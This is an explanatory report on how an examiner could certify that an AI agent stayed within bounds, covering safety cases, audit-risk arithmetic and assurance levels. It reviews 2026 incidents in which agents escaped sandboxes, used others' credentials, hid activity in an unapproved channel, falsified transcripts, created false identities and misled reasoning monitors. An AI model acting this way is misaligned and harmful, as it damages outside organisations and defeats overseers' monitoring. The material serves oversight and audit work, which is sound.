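1. Every connection from the agent's servers had to go through the filter. The evidence is the cloud provider's routing records, together with tests in which engineers tried and failed to connect by other routes.
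2. The filter refused every address that was not on the approved list. The evidence is a line-by-line review of its code and a set of tests.
3. The agent could not change the filter, the list or the routing. The evidence is the record of access rights.
4. The first three statements were true at every moment of the period. The evidence is an hourly hash of the filter's program and settings, and the provider's log of changes.

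If all four are true, the claim follows and the examiner doesn't have to read a single run. Suppose the examiner records three doubts:

- An agent could hide data in requests to look up domain names, which might bypass the filter. Testers tried this in February and failed, and the relevant settings did not change during the period.
- The filter fetches a new copy of the list every five minutes. A customer removed a server at 10:00 on 12 March, so the filter might have allowed a connection to it at 10:03. An independent traffic record shows no connection to that server between 10:00 and 10:05.
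- The filter may let everything through while it restarts. It restarted 26 times, for about 40 seconds each time. Nobody has tested what happens then, so this doubt remains open.

The delay in updating the list is an example of a general problem: a fact can change between the check and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen puts an expiry time on each piece of evidence the hub uses, which limits the time between the two but does not eliminate it.

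The open doubt doesn't invalidate the case, because the examiner can check the connections of the affected runs in the traffic record. If each run takes 2.4 minutes, about 300 runs were in progress during the 26 restarts. If the filter was also off for nine days in March, about 50,000 more runs need the same check. The certificate would then be based on the design for most of the period and on the traffic record for the rest. Without that record, the examiner would have to exclude the restarts and those nine days.

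Most of the work is in the fourth step, because a barrier that is very reliable on any one day can still fail within half a year. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound each day, independently of the other days, the chance that it is sound on all 181 days is only 83 per cent. The examiner therefore needs evidence about every change to the filter, the list, the routing and the servers, and about what the filter does when it crashes. If the filter blocks all traffic when it crashes, the company loses some work during an outage but the barrier stays sound.

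### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It explains that each new level of capability brings new complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

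The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends removing training tasks that reward cheating and blocking progress when signs that a model recognises tests reach a set threshold. Engineers would use versions of the model from the training run to attack its sandbox, the closed environment where it works, and repair any gaps they find. The company would keep transcripts of agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite and run live monitors with high recall.

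*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how people would review the case. A member of another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to verify the contents. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. The company would also need a plan to pause all relevant runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

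The dissent and the plan to pause would also be useful in a case for a certificate, because they require someone to look for doubts and act on any that prove justified. But OpenAI's proposal is about whether a training run may go ahead, and The Indian Express notes that it does not cover deployment. An examiner certifying a past period would also need to know when each safeguard was working. The leaders with a veto work for the operator, so their approval can't replace an independent examiner's.

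In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that doing everything on it would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about its reliance on enumerating the remaining risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would help an examiner, because blocked attempts are evidence about both the agent and the safeguard.

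By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually test the containment by trying to reach the internet from inside it.

### The probability that remains

A sound barrier makes a violation impossible, so a violation can happen only if the barrier was unsound at some time. The probability of a violation is therefore a product:

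*P(violation) = P(barrier unsound at some time) × P(violation, given that it was unsound)*

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same product for software, multiplying the probability that a program is faulty by the probability that it fails if it is faulty. An examiner usually has only an upper limit for each factor, and multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. If there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the filter was unsound at some time, and at most a 20 per cent chance that the agent would then have opened a forbidden connection, the probability of a violation is at most 1 per cent.

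The second factor is hard to defend. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked connection is likely to get through during a 40-second gap, even though such a gap may seem harmless if the agent rarely tries a forbidden address. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the persistence of models built for long tasks gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. One such model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. An examiner who can't justify a figure for the second factor should set it at 100 per cent, which leaves a 5 per cent probability of a violation in the example.

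### Adding evidence from operation

Operating evidence can reduce the doubt about the barrier, but the examiner has to count the agent's attempts to reach forbidden addresses, because only those attempts test the filter. A million clean runs without such an attempt are no evidence that the filter would have stopped one. If the filter faced 1,200 attempts and stopped them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.25 per cent on the share of attempts that get through, provided later attempts are of the same kind.

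Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate how a belief based on design combines with such a record. Suppose an expert has a doubt *x* that a system's failure probability is below *y*. In the worst case that fits this belief, the system always fails if the doubt is justified, and otherwise fails with probability *y*. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most:

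*x + y − xy*

For an expert who is 99 per cent confident that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 forbidden attempts, this limit is 1.05 per cent, or about 1 in 95. Almost all of it comes from the remaining 1 per cent of doubt. After 50 attempts without a failure, the limit falls to 0.057 per cent, close to 1 in 2,000, because a filter that always fails would have stopped none of them.

This method never brings the limit below 1 in 2,000, however many attempts the filter stops. At that rate, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one of another 1,200 attempts would get through, which is far too high for the behaviour claim. Bishop and colleagues show that the limit can fall further if the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. They think experts would find that easier to defend than a tiny failure rate.

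They also describe how engineers combined the two kinds of evidence for the software responsible for shutting down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim than before. Regulators accepted this figure on the basis of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. After they licensed the reactor, extensive tests under realistic conditions supported the figure with high confidence.

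Rushby and colleagues suggest that aviation builds confidence in stages. About a thousand test flights can't justify a prediction for the 100 million or more flights that a successful type of aircraft may make, but they can help to justify the first six months with a small fleet. A clean record from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory of how certification works and proposed experiments to test it. The invented company could similarly give a new version of its agent to a few customers first.

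### Two lines of evidence with a shared flaw

An examiner who has both a safety case and a clean search of the record might treat their errors as independent. If each had a 5 per cent chance of missing a violation and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 0.25 per cent of the time.

But the filter tests and the logs may both depend on the same list of the agent's servers. The examiner used the list to confirm that every server was behind the filter, and the company used it to decide where to collect logs. If an engineer set up an eleventh server and never added it to the list, both would miss a violation there. Suppose such omissions account for 3 percentage points of each check's 5 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the remaining errors are independent. The chance that both miss it is then 3.04 per cent, about twelve times what it would be if all the errors were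 independent. Comparing the list with the cloud provider's bill might reduce this chance, but more tests of the filter or a second reading of the logs would hardly change it.

Safety engineers call this a two-legged argument. A British defence standard recommended such arguments in the 1990s, but Bishop and colleagues note that it gave no guidance on how much confidence a second leg adds. Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied the question in 2007 using a probability model, with statistical testing as one leg and mathematical verification of the program as the other. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. They also found that adding a second leg could lower confidence in the claim even when the new evidence entirely supported it. They did not say how often this would happen when experts judge real systems.

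In the running example, an apparent sign of good behaviour can lower the examiner's confidence in the filter. Suppose the examiner thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that traffic bypassed the filter, and then learns that the filter's log contains no blocked attempts in six months. In earlier half-years the agent tried about 200 forbidden addresses, often by following old links in documents. If there is only a 1 per cent chance of seeing no attempts when traffic goes through the filter, the probability that traffic bypassed it rises from 2 to 67 per cent.

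### Does the doubt only move to the barrier?

A design argument replaces doubt about the agent with doubt about the barrier, which is an improvement if the barrier is easier to understand than the agent. The filter gives the same answer every time it compares the same address with the same list, and an engineer can read all its code. The agent's behaviour, by contrast, depends on a very large model and on every document it reads. The filter is also the same for every run, so repairing a fault in it protects all later runs.

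The improvement is smaller than the length of the filter's code suggests, because the filter depends on operating systems, routing and name lookups that are far more complex. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got around its network isolation through a gap in the name-lookup configuration, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. When estimating how likely the barrier was to be unsound, the examiner has to include these systems and allow for an agent that looks for gaps, which could find one that years of ordinary traffic had not exposed. OpenAI concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

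The examiner can address doubts about the bound on connections by checking the barrier against a traffic record kept by someone other than the operator. No barrier enforces the bound on deception, so doubts about the agent remain.

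## Comparing the method with AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI agents got past barriers that their operators believed were sound, and entered the computers of organisations that had not agreed to it. Suppose that each operator had asked for the following certificate about the second quarter of the year, and that an examiner had signed it on 15 July:

*Between 1 April and 30 June 2026, no AI agent run by the operator gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system.*

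The date of each event determines whether this statement was false, and the date the operator or the victim discovered the event determines whether the examiner could have known.

### When each incident happened and who noticed

| Incident | Event | Operator knew | Public disclosure | Who noticed first | In service or under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | By 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI | Internal use, not a public product |
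| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | Under test |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Under test |
| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic | Under test |
| Google's Gemini model, three companies | May | Not reported | By late September | Not reported | Under test |
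| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 26 August | AISI | Under test |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, Canberra time. The email came 83 days after the breach by either country's calendar, but combining the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email gives 84. The start and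 end dates of a certificate's period are ambiguous in the same way, so the certificate should state a time zone.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's inquiry will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the break-in on its systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to the break-in on 20 July. The agents had been taking a test of their ability to break into computers.

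Anthropic began searching its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had identified three incidents by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

There is much less evidence for the Gemini incident. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life covers it in one paragraph of *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026) and doesn't say when Google discovered it. The site also reports that people consider it the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's fourth incident happened four months earlier.

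### Certificates signed on 15 July

The Medicare breach would have made OpenAI's certificate false. OpenAI also reports that on 13 and 26 May, agents in training used other people's Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. Most readers would call this unauthorised access, but an operator might argue that anyone may use credentials left in public. Whoever defines the bound should decide before the period starts whether it allows this.

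An examiner on 15 July would not have found the Medicare breach in the company's records, because OpenAI discovered it in a later review. The records would have shown a related problem that OpenAI's incident team discovered on 5 July. Agents had gained administrator control of one of the company's own internal services, first doing so on 26 June. This does not make the certificate false, because it covers only other organisations' systems. If it had covered "any computer system", OpenAI would have had evidence against it ten days before the examiner signed.

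An examiner could also have rejected a control claim about OpenAI's test environment, because agents there had gained unintended access to the internet by 26 May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an internal team saw some of this in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant it was. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. If the examiner had interviewed only the leaders, they could have answered honestly and still left out what the internal team had seen. The examiner would have needed to interview both groups and read the alerts.

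Anthropic's certificate would also have been false, since its earliest incident in the quarter was in April. On 15 July, neither Anthropic nor the two victims it later reached knew about the incidents, so interviewing them would not have revealed any. But Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet access, and anyone could have disproved this by trying to open an outside web page from one of them. Anthropic lists checks of this kind among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. An examiner who tested the barrier, as in a safety case, would have been more likely to find the problem than one who relied on interviews.

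If the report about Gemini is correct, a certificate for Google would also have been false, though it is unclear whether Google knew by mid-July. AISI has no known violation in the quarter. Its incident came later, and it is now auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour.

### The same certificates with tests left out

If the certificates covered only agents that operators provide to customers, all four would have been literally true, as far as anyone has disclosed. Anthropic's and Google's incidents happened in tests, and the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a public product.

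If the certificate had covered all agents "except those under test", there would have been a dispute over whether OpenAI's Medicare agent was under test. Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI found the breach in a review of training and evaluation runs. But the agent's task was ordinary internet research, so an exclusion limited to cybersecurity tests would probably not have covered it. The examiner should therefore list the included and excluded systems by name, because labels such as "test" and "in service" leave out training runs and staff's own use.

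Operators can reasonably argue that a certificate should leave out tests. They remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so its behaviour in those tests may be a poor guide to the product's behaviour. OpenAI found that one measure of its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Both claims come from the companies themselves, but they give a customer some reason to accept a certificate that covers only the product.

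Excluding tests from the certificate is much harder to defend to anyone else. The agents entered real organisations, some of which had no connection with AI testing. An insurer that covers the operator's liability would also pay for damage from a test. If the certificate leaves tests out, its title and first sentence should make this clear, because a reader who sees "no unauthorised access" will otherwise assume that the statement applies to the whole company.

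### Anthropic's two searches

The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and an examiner would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Anthropic instead used AI agents to search the runs.

The July search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained the January incident. Anthropic attributes the omission to the volume of data and its wish to disclose quickly. If an examiner had relied on the July search to certify January to March, the certificate would have been false, even though the search took place nearly four months after the quarter ended.

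Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is useful evidence, but four known cases are a weak test of recall. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show only that recall is at least 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic was also examining itself, using its own model as the reviewer.

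In a separate test, the company checked whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most worrying incident, in which the model Mythos 5 published harmful software. The reasoning asserted that the surroundings were simulated, so the monitor judged that no real harm was taking place. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An examiner should therefore not cancel an alert because of the agent's explanation.

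In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. Anthropic's findings about which organisations the models had entered did not change. A certificate would therefore have needed correction on this point only if it described the models' intentions as well as their access.

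### METR's examination at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying the attack on Hugging Face. They wanted to explain a known incident rather than certify a period of operation, but they faced many of the same problems an examiner would face.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give it as 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the start at 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it used date from 7 July or later. Either period leaves out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on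 OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident. An examiner who let the operator choose the dates could sign an accurate certificate that excluded the most important events.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through an unapproved channel. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the channel. That may be enough to explain an attack by about 700 agents, but certifying that no violation occurred would also require ruling out violations in the missing activity.

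METR described gaps in the data in its second private report to OpenAI, which responded by inviting the researchers back for two more days with a fuller set. An examiner should likewise report gaps while they can still be filled. Some of the gaps METR found could no longer be filled. OpenAI told METR that rebuilding the affected service on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the storage of the compromised version, but METR saw none of the messages exchanged between 26 June and the rebuild. It relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

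Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate. METR estimates that in about 7 per cent of them, agents had made at least one action look like a different one. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings conflict unless they concern different logs, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A certificate's examiner would have to resolve this, because if an agent can change its own transcript, the transcript alone can't show that the agent stayed within a bound.

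The transcripts were so long that the researchers had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account. Using a different company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but not necessarily the errors.

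METR accepted no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings. A certificate should disclose such terms because they affect how much a reader can trust the examiner's independence.

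### AISI's review of 122 runs

In July, AISI, a government body that tests AI models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and created false identities to win approval for it. A project maintainer rejected the code.

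Violations this common are easy to find by random sampling. A sample of 30 runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, whereas a sample of 55,000 runs would have been needed for the same chance in Anthropic's case.

Violation rates differed widely between models. Mythos 5 committed 17 of the 19 violations, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other 2 in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The remaining 44 runs, divided among five models, had none. Even if those runs were independent and all five models had the same violation rate, the upper limit on that rate would be 6.6 per cent.

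The runs were not all independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This is an example of violations coming in bursts, which makes them harder to count. AISI lists 19 actions but describes them as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one agent. A certificate that reports the number of violations has to define what counts as one.

AISI had allowed the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving people or targeting outside systems. So a bound of "no internet access" would not have applied, and a bound of "no breach of instructions" might not have caught the false identities. AISI's staff had to judge afterwards which actions went beyond the test. If AISI had listed the permitted destinations and actions beforehand, an outside examiner could have checked AISI's count of those actions. AISI plans an independent review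 by METR.

### How long to wait before signing

An examiner who waits longer before signing is more likely to learn of a violation. The table shows which second-quarter violations had been discovered by each of four possible signing dates.

| Signing date | Days after 30 June | Operators knew of | The public knew of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 15 | No reported access to outside systems | None |
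| 31 July | 31 | Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic's incidents |
| 15 August | 46 | Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare breach | Anthropic's incidents |
| 30 September | 92 | The same, and perhaps the Gemini incident | All three cases |

OpenAI may have known by 28 July that its agents had used outside accounts during the quarter. On that day, OpenAI (2026) mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed in other tests, but gave no dates. It also wrote that its review "to date" had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach did not make this careful no-finding claim false, because it was much smaller, but a reader who took the claim to mean that there were no other break-ins would have been wrong.

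The examiner in the running example signs on 15 August, at least three days after OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government for another four weeks, so an examiner who relied on public sources would have missed the breach. The operator should therefore have to report any suspected violation to the examiner at once, even if it has not finished investigating or told the victim.

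Waiting would not have been enough without a search. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the July attack. Anthropic also began its search in response to that attack, and within two days it found three incidents in data it already had. If Hugging Face had not noticed anything, both companies might not have looked for months. Searching the whole record before signing would have been more useful than waiting another month, though Anthropic's January incident is a reason to allow time for a second search with a different selection of runs.

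The delays in these cases can't establish a safe waiting time. An incident enters the table only after somebody discovers and discloses it, so the longest delays may belong to incidents that are still unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and that it wants companies to log them systematically. OpenAI and Anthropic describe reviews of training, tests and other internal work, not of customers' runs, so the lack of disclosed incidents in customer service is only weak evidence that none occurred.

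### What affected organisations can tell an examiner

In one case, evidence from the victim was decisive. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and suspected a connection with the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. Because the two companies' records were separate, the match was much stronger evidence than either record alone.

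In the other cases, Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so an examiner can't treat silence from outsiders as evidence of good behaviour. An examiner would have learned little by asking them whether anything had happened, but could have given them a time and an address from the operator's network record and asked them to check that connection. This works only for recorded connections. For the rest, the examiner could publish the period under examination and the operator's network addresses, and invite anyone who saw suspicious traffic from those addresses to get in touch before the signing date.

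Outsiders also need time to reply. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security reports, and Services Australia staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. If the examiner's question reaches an organisation the day before the certificate is due, the examiner can't conclude anything from the lack of an answer.

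## Choosing the level of assurance, wording the certificate and correcting it

By the signing date, the examiner has a reconciled log, the results of a search, perhaps a safety case, and any replies from outsiders, and must decide how strong a statement this evidence supports. An accountant would normally do this under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Sustainability reports now have a separate standard, but ISAE 3000 stays in use for other subjects, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

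### Limited and reasonable assurance

The examiner and the client agree before the work starts whether the assurance will be limited or reasonable. For limited assurance in the running example, the examiner might interview the engineers, compare monthly totals and read a small sample of runs. For reasonable assurance, the examiner would also assess where violations could arise, test the filter if the conclusion depends on it, and get more evidence from outside the company.

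The IAASB requires limited assurance to raise readers' confidence "to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential", and allows any level from there to just below reasonable assurance. It sets no percentage for either level. Two certificates with the same wording can therefore represent very different amounts of work, so the examiner has to describe the work in more detail than for reasonable assurance and state that the level of assurance is substantially lower.

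An examiner providing only limited assurance does less work but still has to follow up on warning signs. For example, if a monitor flags a run and the log of the server that the run contacted is missing, the examiner has to keep investigating until the evidence shows whether the claim is probably sound or materially wrong. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the certificate has to reflect that.

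An operator might ask for the weaker level once the evidence starts to look bad. IAASB forbids the examiner to agree to a change of terms without reasonable justification, or to disregard evidence collected before the change. But the examiner can use different levels for different bounds, with a separate conclusion on each. The invented company could get reasonable assurance on its agent's connections and limited assurance on its handling of personal data.

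### What "in all material respects" allows

Limited and reasonable assurance use the same threshold of materiality, as ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains, so choosing limited assurance doesn't make the examiner more tolerant of violations. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the people who will use the report. IAASB has the examiner consider its size, how many people it affects, whether someone caused it deliberately, whether it breaks a law and how serious the consequences are. In one of IAASB's examples, a company has complied with nine provisions of a law and broken a tenth, and the examiner has to judge whether it complied with the law as a whole.

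Certifying that an agent complied "in all material respects" works well for a spending limit, because no customer would decide differently if the agent spent £50,000.40 against a limit of £50,000. It works badly for forbidden connections, because one connection could be a harmless request for the time or the theft of a hospital's records. An examiner who thought a connection harmless could still use this wording, and the reader might never learn that the connection took place.

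The IAASB also tells the examiner to consider the common needs of the intended users as a group, and ordinarily not those of one particular user. If the agent entered a forbidden server, the server's owner would probably not be an intended user, although the violation matters most to them.

A better solution is to put any tolerance into the bound before the period starts. The company could write that removing a server from the approved list takes effect after five minutes, which covers the delay in its filter. Any connection to that server after that is a violation, and the examiner can leave out "material" when concluding on the bound. The word can still apply to the description of the system, where a small error, such as giving 1,000,000 runs when the true number was 999,988, would not change anyone's decision.

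The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024 2027* (2026) schedules a revision of ISA 320, the standard on materiality in financial audits, to begin in 2027. Because that project is about financial audits, operators and examiners will probably still have to decide for themselves how to treat a single grave violation.

### The audit risk model

Auditors often use a formula to decide how much searching they need to do:

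*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Suppose the examiner accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent, assumes that the agent would certainly break the bound without controls (an inherent risk of 1), and estimates that the company's controls miss half of all violations (a control risk of 0.5). Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10 per cent.

For an AI system, inherent risk depends on the model, its tasks and its users. Control risk depends on whether the filter and the company's own monitoring worked every day of the period. Detection risk covers all of the examiner's work, including the search for missing logs, the examiner's monitor and the people who review its alerts, so a monitor with 90 per cent recall would not be enough by itself in this example. If reviewers' mistakes reduce the share of violations caught to 81 per cent, detection risk is 19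 per cent and audit risk is 9.5 per cent. To bring audit risk back to 5 per cent without catching more violations, the examiner would need evidence that the controls miss no more than 26 per cent of them.

The IAASB's ISAE 3000 lists the same three components, but says that assessing them is a matter of professional judgement and can't be measured precisely. It also says that control risk is a less useful concept when the examiner is reporting on a control. For the control claim, the certificate is about the filter itself, so the examiner can't also rely on the filter to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion.

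Multiplying the factors gives a wrong answer unless the examiner estimates detection risk for violations that got past the controls. The company's filter blocks ordinary attempts to reach a forbidden address, so those that get through are mostly unusual, like the command relayed in April. If the search misses 10 per cent of planted violations but 40 per cent of the unusual ones, audit risk is 20 per cent instead of 5.

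The formula also treats the half-year as one event, although an agent can try many times in that period. If the filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and the agent makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 per cent. The control risk in the formula should be this 87 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent chance that any single attempt gets through.

A relying party needs to know how likely a clean certificate is to be false, and this probability is higher than the calculated audit risk even when the inputs are correct. Among 1,000 operators like the one in the first calculation, 500 would have a violation that gets past the controls, and the examiner's search would find 450 of these. The examiner would then sign 550 clean certificates, of which 50, or about 9 per cent, would be false. The audit risk is only 5 per cent because those 50 are divided by all 1,000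 operators.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose another scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for auditing companies that develop the most capable AI models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much it must take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example conclusion | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
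| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and a little internal information about that system | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
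| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, detailed logs, and any system, process or decision | The auditor sees all major training runs and deployments, and computing records rule out large hidden runs | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs everywhere, hardware inspection and visits at short notice | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions on training, even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

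Brundage and colleagues give these cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and they are for companies much larger than the one in the running example.

The example conclusions resemble the three claims. The AAL-1 example is a no-finding claim about what a model can do, and the AAL-2 example is partly a control claim about a release procedure. Only the AAL-3 and AAL-4 examples come close to a behaviour claim, and they describe what the company did, not what its AI agents did.

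A narrow certificate doesn't correspond exactly to one level on this scale. To check every run of one office agent, an examiner needs complete logs, and AAL-2, as Brundage and colleagues define it, provides only samples. But the examiner doesn't need to read the company's internal messages or inspect its other models, as an AAL-3 auditor could. Examiners should therefore describe the access they had instead of giving only a level.

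In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, though in a later passage they call AAL-3 at least very difficult and only AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even AAL-2 is ambitious, because audits from that level upwards require months of deep access, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes as the most expansive audit scope proposed in the literature.

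No completed pilot of AAL-3 or AAL-4 appears to be public. The closest development is Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access like that of employees, as NPR reports. Such access is part of AAL-3, but the agreement alone doesn't provide the computing records or the authority to examine any decision. Companies might be running pilots that outsiders don't know about, since contracts with evaluators are usually confidential and sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret.

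### When the operator may be deceiving the examiner

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says, and at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Most examiners of an office agent would be in a similar position. They can find an honest mistake, such as a server missing from a list, more easily than a deliberately hidden server.

The IAASB requires the examiner to ask management for a written statement that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. The statement is useful because a manager has to sign it, but it can't replace other evidence the examiner could reasonably expect to get. For example, if the company writes that its agent runs on ten servers, the examiner still needs the cloud provider's bill.

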